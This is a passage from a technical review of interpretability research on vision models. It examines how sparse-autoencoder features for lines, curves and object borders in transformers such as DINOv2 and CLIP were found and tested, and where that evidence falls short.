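Some of the missing tests would be of limited use here. The researchers left out optimised images because earlier work had found them less informative than strongly activating photographs and often hard to interpret in vision transformers. Rebuilding a detector by hand would also be much harder because the attention weights change with every image.

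The lack of controls with straight lines is a more serious problem. Rotating the drawings through a full turn rules out a feature that responds only to a line's orientation, but not one that responds to a horizontal stroke near the top of a patch. The top of an arch might fall there, while an upside-down arch would have its horizontal part near the bottom, so such a feature would show a single peak without detecting curvature. Drawing straight strokes at different heights would test this explanation, but the study doesn't report such a test.

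The evidence also lacks photographs with intermediate activations, so a feature's moderate activations could come mostly from fur or lettering. The researchers chose the features because their patches looked like curves, so the plot doesn't show how many features respond to curves without looking like curve detectors. In the introduction, the researchers say they proved that the features cover all angles. The tuning test makes this plausible for one layer of one model but doesn't prove it.

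### How the circuits work

In the same study, the researchers also try to show how early features combine. They build a residual replacement model, a simplified version of the transformer in which SAE features replace the residual stream at each layer. Each feature is a node in a graph, and each layer also has an error node for what its SAE failed to reconstruct. Edges connect features in neighbouring layers. To keep the graph small, the researchers average each feature over all tokens and do not represent the attention and feedforward steps separately.

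They estimate the importance of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as:

I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the output of interest, normally the score of the correct class minus the average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a curve feature has activation 2.0 in the current image and a median of 0.5. If each unit of curve adds 0.4 to a "round object" feature, and each unit of "round object" adds 0.5 to the class score, then the importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.3. This approximates how much the class score would drop through "round object" if the curve feature were set to its median. The approximation assumes linear effects, so it can be wrong when a large change makes the network behave differently.

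A circuit is a small part of this graph. The researchers start in the final layer with the k features that matter most to the class score. In the layer before, they add up each feature's edges to the features already in the circuit and keep the k features with the highest totals. They repeat this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models added up all of a feature's outgoing edges instead. For example, a curve feature might contribute 0.3 to "round object", which is already in the circuit, while a green feature contributes 0.1 to it and 0.5 to features outside the circuit. The green feature ranks higher under the earlier methods, with a total of 0.6, but the curve feature ranks higher when only edges into the circuit count.

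Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers also adapted LibraGrad, a correction that cuts or rescales some of the paths along which gradients travel backwards. A computational shortcut made the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image.

### What the faithfulness scores measure

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's class score a circuit C retains compared with the full graph G, after subtracting the score of an empty circuit:

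faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The researchers calculated this for 1,500 random ImageNet validation images and combined the results over circuits of different sizes, as an area under the curve. The scores, in percent, were:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
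| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, older selection rule | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, new selection rule | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, new rule and corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, new rule and corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The comparison with neurons strongly supports using SAE features as the parts of a circuit. Most of the improvement over the older rule came from the gradient correction, especially in CLIP, where the new rule alone added only 1.5 points.

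The supervised ViT's score of 94.1% covers circuits ranging from no features to all of them, so it does not show that the small diagrams in the study account for 94.1% of the model's decisions. The Granny Smith diagram, described below, keeps three features per layer. Another diagram of the same model includes a feature numbered 3,063, so three features are at most about 0.1% of that layer's dictionary. The diagrams are therefore near the small end of the range of circuits that the score covers.

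A second score measures how much of the model's performance disappears when the researchers set the circuit's features to their median. It was above 99% for all three models, but random circuits scored between 78.1% and 90.1%, so it doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones well. The researchers also checked the connections inside the circuits by ablating features in one layer and measuring how far the circuit's features in later layers fell. They fell by an average of 54.5% in the supervised ViT, 54.8% in DINOv2 and 53.8% in CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This is real evidence that the features influence each other, because the test ablates features instead of relying only on gradients.

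### From lines to curves

To study a curve feature instead of a class prediction, the researchers replaced the class score m with the feature's activation. Their main example is L3#801 in the supervised ViT, which responds to the upper half of a round shape. In its circuit, colour contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector, L1#299. Line detectors then feed a curve detector, L2#579, and line and curve detectors together feed L3#801. The circuits for a curve feature in DINOv2 and another in CLIP also combine lines at different angles.

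This resembles the sequence in InceptionV1, where contrast features feed line detectors and line detectors feed curve detectors. The Yonsei team suggests that the two architectures share mechanisms for processing images. However, the evidence for this sequence is weaker in the transformer, because averaging over tokens removes the spatial layout that can be seen in InceptionV1's weights. The transformer circuit shows only that more line activity somewhere in the image goes with more curve activity somewhere in the image.

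As a result, the circuit does not show whether the model joins lines across patches. If one token contains both a rising and a falling stroke, a feedforward step could combine them into a small arch without information from neighbouring tokens. If the strokes are in adjacent patches, attention has to bring them together. Both cases could produce the same edge from "line" to "curve" in the averaged graph. Distinguishing them would require analysing the tokens separately and blocking attention between the two patches.

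The faithfulness scores don't settle this either, because they concern class predictions, and the study gives no separate score for the curve circuits. The researchers ablated features such as graffiti in their work on spurious correlations, but they don't report removing the curve features and measuring the effect on recognition.

Circuits for whole images suggest where line and curve features might be useful. For a picture of a street sign, features in the supervised ViT progress from stripes in layer 0 to diagonal lines in layer 1, curves in layer 2 and recognisable characters from layer 3 on. In CLIP's circuit for a tennis ball, features for the two sides and the lower edge of the ball appear in layer 4, before a feature for round objects in layer 5. The supervised ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith apple contains mostly features for green up to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear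 in layer 6, and a feature specific to this kind of apple combines colour and shape in layer 9.

For the tabby cat circuit, by contrast, the researchers describe features for fur, whiskers, eyes, stripes and the cat's face, but don't mention its outline. This example shows that a model can have line and curve features in its early layers without their being prominent in a particular decision. It doesn't show that the outline was irrelevant, because a small diagram for one image can leave out features of moderate importance.

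The position features also appear in the circuit for L3#509, which responds to the left side of an object. Sharper position features in layer 0 combine into a broader one in layer 1, which contributes to L3#509. The layer 2 error node also contributes, so L3#509 depends partly on content that the SAE did not capture. L3#509 is closer to a boundary feature than the small curves are, because the left side of an object depends on where the object is. However, the researchers don't test whether it follows the object's border or covers the left part of the object.

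### When features settle during training

All of these results come from trained models. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed features through the training of a much smaller supervised model, ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers and tokens with 192 entries. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), reaching 72.55% accuracy, and repeated the experiment on a smaller dataset with broad object classes.

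Researchers trained SAEs with 960 entries on the class token at different layers and epochs. To follow a feature, they compared how it ranked the test images at one layer and epoch with how features at other layers and epochs ranked them. They both applied the original SAE to the other layer or epoch and looked for the best match in an SAE trained there, then used the higher of the two similarities. For each epoch, they calculated the feature's average layer, giving more weight to layers where the match was stronger. If this average moves from layer 6 to layer 3.5, the feature has drifted by −2.5 layers. They counted a feature as migrating if it drifted by more than one layer and was not too widely spread across layers.

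Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. In the parts of training with the strongest movement, the average drift was about −2.5 layers. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, never involving more than 4% of the features from any layer and epoch on ImageNet. The deeper layers became stable sooner and more completely than the early ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect if simple features settled first and complex ones formed on top of them. Some early-layer features still remained detectable for a long time, although the layer where they were clearest changed.

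Järve and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about lines and curves, because they labelled features by how specific they were to image classes and had no category for lines. At epoch 1, 70 of the 825 active features they labelled (about 8%) were specific to one class. By epoch 300, 461 of 1,406 were (about 33%). This fits the idea that general features form before class-specific ones, but a feature that isn't tied to a class need not represent a line, and many such features could be hard to interpret.

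The class token is also poorly suited to detecting L0#5 or a small curve, because a local feature can appear there only after attention has carried it over from the patch tokens. In addition, the similarity threshold depends on each feature's best match at any other layer or epoch. If that match is 0.2, the method counts the feature as present wherever the similarity exceeds 0.1, so weak matches can make a feature seem to persist or migrate. The researchers trained with a single random seed and note that stronger claims would need several. To measure directly when line and curve features form, one could train SAEs on patch tokens from each checkpoint and show the model the same drawn curves throughout training.

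## Object-border features in DINOv2

The Yonsei team drew features at random and sorted them into categories, none of which was for object borders. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues instead ranked DINOv2's features by how much each one adds to the output of a linear classifier that labels the regions of an image. The top 50 features were active along the outlines of objects, so the researchers call them border concepts. A "concept" in their study is an entry in an SAE dictionary.

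Fel and colleagues trained the 32,000-entry SAE described earlier on the output tokens of the base-sized DINOv2 with four registers. Training ran for 50 epochs on 1.4 million ImageNet images. Segmentation and classification heads receive the same tokens, so it is easy to calculate what each concept contributes to a task. Because the SAE uses output tokens, its border concepts come from the end of the network, long after the small lines and curves of the early layers.

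### Tying the dictionary to real tokens

Training an SAE twice can produce quite different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In one comparison, the second most important concept for rabbits had no real counterpart in another run (similarity of only 0.58). A border concept that appears in only one run would be weak evidence about DINOv2.

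To measure the problem, the researchers paired each entry of one dictionary with an entry of the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total similarity:

stability(D, D′) = max over pairings ( average cosine similarity of the paired entries )

A TopK SAE for DINOv2 scored 0.542. In *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the same work, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) take values near 0.5 to mean that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. They may be right, but an average near 0.5 could also mean that every concept has shifted and none has survived intact. With two entries, for example, similarities of 1.0 and 0.1 average 0.55, which fits their interpretation, but two similarities of 0.55 give the same average.

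An ordinary SAE can place its dictionary entries anywhere, including in directions where no real token lies. The archetypal SAE removes this freedom by making each entry a weighted average of real tokens:

D = SA

Here A holds the tokens, and each row of S holds nonnegative weights that add up to one, which define a weighted average of the tokens. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the tokens. With only two tokens, (2, 0) and (0, 2), an entry could be 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5), but not (3, 0) or (−1, 1).

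Averaging over every token would be impractical. With 1.4 million images of 261 tokens each, S would need about 12 trillion weights for a dictionary of 32,000 entries. The researchers therefore group similar tokens with K-means clustering and use the group averages, C, in place of A. The DINOv2 dictionary uses 128,000 of these averages, which still leaves S with about 4.1 billion weights. Group averages lose the most extreme tokens, so a relaxed version lets each entry move a little way outside the hull:

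D = SC + Λ, with a limit on the size of Λ

*Into the Rabbit Hull* refers to its SAE as the relaxed version, although the formula it gives has no Λ.

*Archetypal SAE* compares several methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 entries. Convex NMF is an older way of factorising data, and the last column measures how far the entries lie from real tokens:

| Method | Variance recovered | Stability | Distance from real tokens |
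|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed SAE is about as stable as the older method and reconstructs tokens about as well as the TopK SAE. Some of the stability may come from a shared starting point. In the pseudocode, each dictionary entry starts as one of the group averages, so runs that use the same averages begin with the same dictionary. The comparison also used dictionaries with about 200 of 2,000 entries active, while the border concepts come from a dictionary with 8 of 32,000 active, and there is no separate stability figure for them.

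A stable concept can still mix an object's outline with other features, such as fur. *Archetypal SAE* includes a test of such mixing, which uses collages of four objects to check whether each kind of object gets its own concept. For DINOv2, the relaxed SAE reached 94.5% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81.4%. But the test pooled each image's tokens into one vector, which discards their locations, so it provides no evidence about outlines. Fel and colleagues give a more relevant example from an earlier dictionary of 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, in which one concept is active on the edges of flower petals.

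### Scoring a concept's importance

The importance score follows from two linear steps. The SAE approximates the tokens A as ZD, where Z holds the activations of the concepts and D their directions. A linear head with weights W turns tokens into outputs, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "sofa" on every patch. Putting the two together gives:

Y = AWᵀ ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ)

The matrix DWᵀ has a row for each concept and a column for each output. Each entry is the dot product of a concept's direction with the head's weights for an output, which is the amount that one unit of the concept adds to that output. Multiplying by the concept's average activation over all tokens gives its importance:

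importance of concept i for output j = mean(zᵢ) × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

In an invented example, tokens have two entries, and the dictionary consists of fur (1, 0), cushion (0, 1) and border (0.6, 0.8). The head's weights are (3, 1) for "cat" and (1, 3) for "sofa", so the border concept's alignment with "cat" is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

| Concept | Mean activation | Alignment with "cat" | Importance for "cat" | Alignment with "sofa" | Importance for "sofa" |
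|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Border | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.78 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Cushion | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The border concept ranks first for both categories but distinguishes them least. It adds 0.78 to one score and 0.90 to the other, a difference of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for fur and 0.20 for cushion. A high rank therefore means that a concept adds a lot to an output on average, but the concept may have little effect on which label scores highest.

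Within these limits the score is exact. Setting a concept to zero on one token lowers output j by zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ), so the importance is the average effect of deleting the concept from the reconstructed tokens. Fel and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear heads, no score does better on the standard tests of whether importance predicts the effect of a deletion. The score doesn't cover the part of the token that the SAE fails to reconstruct, up to 12% of the variance, which the head can also use.

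### Fifty concepts along outlines

The first version of the study, from October 2025, doesn't name the segmentation data. The 2026 ICLR conference version identifies it as ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labelled regions. In both versions, the researchers report that the 50 most important concepts all follow object contours or spatial boundaries. The concepts were active in a narrow band around the edges of objects, on limbs, outlines and changes in the silhouette. They were active on content as varied as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins, but in much the same position along the outline.

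In an appendix caption of the conference version, Fel and colleagues make the weaker claim that "most" of the important concepts activate along object boundaries. Both claims depend on people looking at activation maps. The raters in the Yonsei study did not know what kind of unit they were judging, but Fel and colleagues describe no such check for the border label. They also don't report how many of 50 randomly chosen concepts the same observer would label as border concepts.

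The main text and the appendices on task-specific concepts also give no figure for the overlap with true object borders. This would be fairly easy to measure, because the region labels in ADE20K show where one object stops and another begins. Suppose a roughly circular cat has a radius of five patches in a 16 by 16 grid. Its outline crosses about 40 of the 256 patches, or 16%. If a concept were active on random patches, about 16% of those patches would fall on the outline, so a concept with 75% of its active patches there would clearly be responding to something near the border. Checking whether it is also active on strong edges inside the object, such as a stripe on the cat's flank, would show whether it responds to object borders or to edges in general.

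Even with good overlap, some of the 50 concepts could represent thin parts that lie at the edge of an object, such as ears, limbs and spines. A patch in this model is 14 pixels wide, so any patch that contains a spine 10 pixels wide also contains its outline, and a spine detector and a border detector would both be active there. The variety in the examples makes it more plausible that some concepts represent parts, since a pure border concept should respond to both cats and towers. In InceptionV1, Gorton's SAE separated a general boundary feature from one for fur boundaries. Checking whether individual DINOv2 concepts stay active when the object changes would show whether a similar distinction exists here.

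The segmentation task may also favor border concepts, because a segmentation head has to label the two sides of a border differently and is likely to put weight on any feature that helps with patches containing both. The high ranking of border concepts shows that DINOv2's tokens contain such features, but not that borders are prominent in the representation as a whole, since 50 concepts are only 0.16% of the dictionary. Repeating the ranking on other networks, including one with random weights, would help separate the effect of the task from what DINOv2 has learned.

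It is also surprising that the top 50 contain no concepts for surfaces, since the head has to label the inside of every region as well as its edge. The way the scores are combined may partly explain this. The formula gives each concept one score per category, so producing a single ranking requires choosing how to combine them. Adding them up would favour a concept that raises many categories at once, like the border in the invented example, over one that is decisive for only one category.

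### Why the border concepts resemble each other

Fel and colleagues also report that the border concepts form a tight cluster in a two-dimensional map of the dictionary. They found that the 100 most important concepts for each task are more alike than random concepts from the same dictionary. Using the same dictionary is a sensible control, because the archetypal constraint alone seems to produce dictionaries that spread over fewer directions.

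They then used the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the segmentation concepts to estimate how many directions the concepts span. Two concepts at right angles have eigenvalues of 1 and 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so a single direction accounts for 90% of the total. The eigenvalues fell off much faster for the segmentation concepts than for random ones, so the group occupies a low-dimensional subspace. When projected onto a plane, the top 500 segmentation concepts formed an arc, whereas random concepts showed no pattern. The researchers suggest that a region of DINOv2's representation is dedicated to object boundaries.

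Selection alone could produce some of this similarity. The score picks concepts that point in a similar direction to the head's weights, and vectors that resemble a third vector tend to resemble each other. If two concepts each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the weights for one category and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the similarity between two random concepts would typically be close to zero. The top concepts for classification and depth estimation were also more alike than random ones, and their eigenvalues fell off quickly too, so the pattern isn't specific to borders. A better comparison would be with concepts chosen by the same score for a head with random weights.

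The similarity results cover 100 concepts and the arc covers 500, but the claim about contours covers only the top 50. The researchers also describe the border concepts as having high absolute cosine similarity, which counts opposite directions as similar. The dictionary contains pairs of entries that point in nearly opposite directions and have contrasting meanings, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or a person on the left and a person on the right. Two border concepts for opposite sides of an object might form such a pair. They would still lie in a shared subspace, but calling them alike would be misleading.

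After studying the geometry of the whole dictionary, Fel and colleagues came to doubt that single directions are the right unit for describing concepts. They proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which concepts are regions around landmark points.

### Concepts that are active off the object

Classification used a larger and more scattered part of the dictionary, which overlapped little with the part used for segmentation. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts was active over much of the background but not on the animal itself. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

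A detector for grass or sofas could give the same activation map, so the researchers checked what the concepts depend on. They covered random parts of an image, passed the result through DINOv2 and the SAE, and recorded the concept's activation. The effect of a location is the average activation over all the masks that leave this location visible:

effect(location) = mean activation, over masks that show the location

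Each map used 8,000 masked images. Masking the animal had the largest effect on the concept, even though the concept was active elsewhere. The concept disappeared when a mask removed the animal, whereas a plain background detector would have stayed active.

Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a kind of negation, roughly "the object is in the image, but not in this patch". The conference version adds a simpler alternative: the background tokens merely carry evidence about the object. This evidence would be useful because the standard DINOv2 classifier uses the average of all patch tokens alongside the class token, so information about a rabbit counts in any patch. The masking test fits both interpretations. It shows that the concept depends on the animal being visible, but the only sign of negation is that the concept does not activate on the animal's own patches. The researchers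 also suggest that spreading out the evidence protects against occlusion. This could help only when part of the animal remains visible, because the concept disappears when the animal is masked.

The "Elsewhere" concepts are a reason for caution about the border concepts. In a blog post about the study, Fel and colleagues point out that a concept isn't necessarily most active at the place that causes the activation. The evidence for border concepts consists mainly of maps of where they are active, and the researchers don't describe a masking test for them, which could separate several explanations. Covering the sofa next to the cat's ear should weaken a concept that responds to the border between them, because the border needs both sides, but should have much less effect on a concept that responds to fur or ears.

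The researchers tested the depth concepts more thoroughly than the border concepts. They altered images in five ways, for instance by blurring away shadows, warping the perspective or keeping contours while softening everything else, and recorded how the concepts used for depth estimation responded. These concepts fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse detail. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, which help to find borders against a blurred background. The depth concepts may therefore carry some boundary information that the segmentation ranking would miss. Applying the same five alterations to the border concepts would show whether they still respond when texture is removed but outlines remain.

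### Does segmentation use only borders?

In the abstract of the October 2025 version, segmentation "relies on boundary detectors". In the abstract of the conference version, it "relies exclusively on boundary detectors", and the abstract on the conference page also includes "exclusively". The introduction of the conference version uses the weaker phrase "concentrates on", which is closer to the evidence.

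A list of the top 50 concepts can't support the stronger wording, because it leaves out the combined effect of the lower-ranked ones. Suppose each of the top 50 adds 1 unit to the output and each of the next 1,000 adds 0.2. The top 50 then add 50 units and the others add 200, so the border concepts supply 20% of the total even though they make up the whole top 50.

A direct test would be to delete the 50 concepts from every token and measure how well the head still labels the image. The researchers don't report this test, though it would take little compute because a linear head has no further layers to run. The control should be deleting 50 other concepts that are active about as often. Scoring patches near borders separately from patches inside regions would also help. If the border concepts represent borders, accuracy should fall mostly near the borders. A similar loss inside the regions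 would mean that the concepts also carry information about categories.

All of these tests concern the head, which researchers train on labelled segmentations after DINOv2 has been trained. The importance score shows that the head uses information about outlines but, like a linear probe, it does not show how DINOv2 computes the outlines or whether any of DINOv2's layers depend on them. To find out, an experimenter would have to suppress border directions in an earlier layer and check whether the output tokens still distinguish the cat from the sofa behind it.

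## How dependable features from sparse autoencoders are

An SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the network uses them. A border concept in DINOv2 may be a unit that the model uses, or it may be one of many ways to divide something that the model represents differently. There are reasons to doubt two assumptions that people usually make when they call such a feature a contour detector. The first is that the patch where the feature is active contains what it responds to, and the second is that a property such as "curve at 40 degrees" has its own direction.

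### Active on one patch because of another

Attention moves information between patches, so in later layers a token on the sofa may hold a good deal of information about the cat. The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 are one example. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for such mismatches between a token's position and its content in a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches. They trained an SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches.

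Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) explains a feature's activation on one token by passing relevance scores backwards from the feature, through the SAE encoder and the transformer layers, to the patches of the input image. The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field in that image. Its developers preferred to use AttnLRP for the backward pass, a set of rules for dividing relevance among the inputs of each step, including attention. They also tried plain gradients and two other attribution methods.

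One feature, which the researchers labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Its effective receptive field pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature is active only when such pills appear with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the active patch might have mistaken the feature for a floor detector.

Han and colleagues checked the maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Suppose an image has four patches. If one ranking restores 50%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the activation after each step, its average is 85%. A ranking that restores 0%, 10%, 60% and 100% averages 42.5%, so it is worse at identifying the patches that drive the activation.

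Across the layers, CaFE restored activations faster than ranking by activation strength did, and AttnLRP did best among the attribution methods. The gain was modest for features that were already active in the right place. The researchers plot these gains but give no numbers in the text, so their size is hard to judge.

The insertion test is an intervention, so it is better causal evidence than the relevance scores alone. But it can mislead for contour features, because pasting a square patch onto a blank canvas creates up to four straight edges that were not in the photograph, and a border feature might respond to those. Filling the missing area with blurred image content would reduce the problem. Han and colleagues don't report results for line, curve or border features.

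They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches did not match their effective receptive fields. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the early cases were all active on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, but with 100 features, the true share could be between roughly 8% and 22% from sampling error alone. The researchers used Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first 100 features may be more general than the rest. They acknowledge that the manual judgements are subjective.

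If other models behave similarly, the small lines and curves that early-layer features detect are probably located where those features are active. This is less certain for the border concepts, because they come from DINOv2's final layer. CaFE could test them directly by showing whether their relevance comes from both sides of an outline.

### What feature edits add

CaFE traces what causes a feature to be active, while Stevens and colleagues edit single SAE features to test their effects. In bird classification, they found features for bird markings and report that modifying these features changed the predicted species in predictable ways.

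A user highlights patches in an image, and the tool adds up their SAE codes, selects the features with the largest totals, and shows other images that activate the same features. To study a contour in an image of a cat on a sofa, one could highlight the patches along the cat's ear and suppress the selected features. If these features represent the border, a segmentation head should misplace the line between cat and sofa but still label the inside of both regions correctly. The edits to markings, sand and grass show that the procedure works for parts and surfaces, which are easier to tell apart from their surroundings than a border is from the fur beside it.

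A successful edit doesn't prove that the feature is a unit of the model. Suppose a segmentation head depends on a border direction, and the SAE has learned a direction halfway between border and fur, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the border direction. Removing one unit of that feature also removes 0.71 units of border signal. The segmentation then changes near outlines, which seems to confirm a border feature but shows only that the learned direction overlaps with something the output depends on.

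### Eight detectors or one ring

Orientation is circular, so a network might represent it as a position on a ring in activation space, and an SAE might then split the ring into separate features, each covering a range of orientations.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take eight curve features spaced 45 degrees apart, each with the activation:

max(0, cos(difference) − 0.7)

where the difference is the angle between the curve and the feature's preferred orientation. For a curve at 20 degrees, the feature at 0 degrees has activation cos 20° − 0.7 = 0.24, and the feature at 45 degrees has cos 25° − 0.7 = 0.21. The other six are inactive. If each feature is an arrow that points at its preferred angle, the weighted sum is:

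0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.21 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0.39, 0.15)

This arrow points to about 21 degrees. Together, the features preserve the angle almost exactly, although none of them stands for 20 degrees.

The radial tuning curve of these features would show eight distinct peaks, and an experimenter might well report eight curve detectors, even if the network represents orientation as a single circular variable. The tuning curves found in InceptionV1 and the supervised ViT are therefore compatible with either separate detectors or a single circular variable.

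The distinction matters when an experimenter deletes features. Deleting the 0-degree feature in the example leaves only the 45-degree feature, so the token now represents a weaker curve at 45 degrees instead of no curve. If the output hardly changed, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use curves. Removing the curve at every angle would require deleting all eight features together.

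### SAE features as tiles

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent such curved sets, or manifolds. Most of the team works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. They distinguish three cases:

| Case | How the SAE represents the curved set |
|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same few features are active for every point and act as coordinates |
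| Shattering | Different points activate nearly separate sets of features, like tiles |
| Dilution | Many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough |

A flat ring lies in a plane, so two coordinates can describe it, but a standard SAE needs at least three directions to cover it. SAE activations can't be negative, so two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of the ring.

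The team first trained SAEs on artificial data made by summing points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. With a 512-entry dictionary, compact capture was best when about four entries were active at a time. Fewer active entries led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week, adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions occupied by the concept's set of activations. They conclude that these SAEs dilute curved sets. Some features for years were active for one year in every ten, and others covered a decade. Moving activations from one day or temperature towards the next changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the geometry affects behaviour.

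These results support tiling in language models. The study's main experiments include no vision model, so the case for tiling in contour features depends on the resemblance between these results and the petals of InceptionV1.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the tiles back together. They marked each feature i as active, s(i) = 1, or inactive, s(i) = −1, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

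p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J(i,j) s(i) s(j) + Σ h(i) s(i) )

The h values account for how often each feature is active. The J values measure how strongly two features occur together, or exclude each other, after allowing for the other features. In the ring example, the features at 0 and 45 degrees are often active together, while those at 0 and 180 degrees never are. Both patterns suggest that the features belong to one family.

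In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often features are active together, but similarity between the features' directions did not. This is a reason for caution about the cluster of border concepts in DINOv2, which Fel and colleagues described using such similarities. In the ring, neighbouring features have a similarity of 0.71, features 90 degrees apart have 0, and opposite ones have −1, so grouping by similarity could split a single family. An Ising analysis of the border concepts might show, for instance, that concepts for the left, top, right and bottom of an object belong together.

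Regrouping has limits because features with mixed meanings blur the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, and Goodfire's summary for a wider audience, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, also doubts that it is the most efficient approach.

Tiling might also partly explain why a retrained SAE gives a different dictionary, since two runs could divide the same ring at different angles, but the example suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Two evenly spaced sets of eight are offset by at most 22.5 degrees, so matched features would have a similarity of at least cos 22.5° ≈ 0.92. The ordinary TopK SAEs for DINOv2 scored only 0.542. A score that low would require much coarser tiles, or curved sets that extend through more dimensions than a flat ring.

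### Blocks instead of single directions

Another approach is to look for whole subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a study from Goodfire, propose block-sparse featurizers, which group the dictionary into blocks of b directions. In the version they use most, the directions D(g) within block g are perpendicular, and the coordinates of token x are:

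z(g) = γ x D(g)ᵀ

where γ is a learned scale. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z(g)‖ and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the token as the sum of z(g)D(g) over the blocks that remain. The coordinates may be negative, so a block can cover a full ring. With b = 1, each block is a single direction, as in an SAE.

A block with two directions could represent the ring from the example. A curve at 20 degrees has coordinates (cos 20°, sin 20°) ≈ (0.94, 0.34), and a curve at 200 degrees has (−0.94, −0.34). Both vectors have length 1, which indicates that a curve is present, and each vector's position within the block gives the curve's angle.

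On synthetic data made by summing simple directions and curved shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching shape. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%, even with as many of its best-fitting directions as the shape needed. The researchers generated the data with the structure the block method assumes, so this result shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

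The most relevant experiment for contours uses InceptionV1. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found one block of 16 dimensions that was active for drawn curves at every orientation. They conclude that the curve neurons and Gorton's SAE features give a fragmented view of one continuous structure. They rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's response into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The table shows the percentage of the variance in each, and the last row applies the same calculation to the eight invented features:

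| Response | Once per turn | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response of the network | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Recovered block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control: once-per-turn signal with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Eight invented features | 47 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

The control shows that noise passing through the block doesn't produce the higher harmonics, so the researchers describe these harmonics as real structure in the network. They also suggest that when a neuron responds every 180 degrees, the response comes from the second harmonic.

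The invented features suggest that the higher harmonics come from narrow tuning. Any narrow tuning curve contains them, because a sharp peak can't consist of a single slow wave. Eight separate detectors give a pattern close to the network's own, so the harmonics don't show that the network treats orientation as one variable. A block of 16 dimensions could also hold the ten known curve neurons on ten separate axes. The experiment does establish that one block can describe the whole curve family, and that the block's response changes continuously with the angle. Learning whether the network computes with one variable or with separate detectors would require studying how later layers use the curves.

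There is less evidence on contours in vision transformers. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A companion post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, shows a block for arches. One part of the block is active at the foot of an arch, and the response moves smoothly to another part at the top, in both viaducts and churches.

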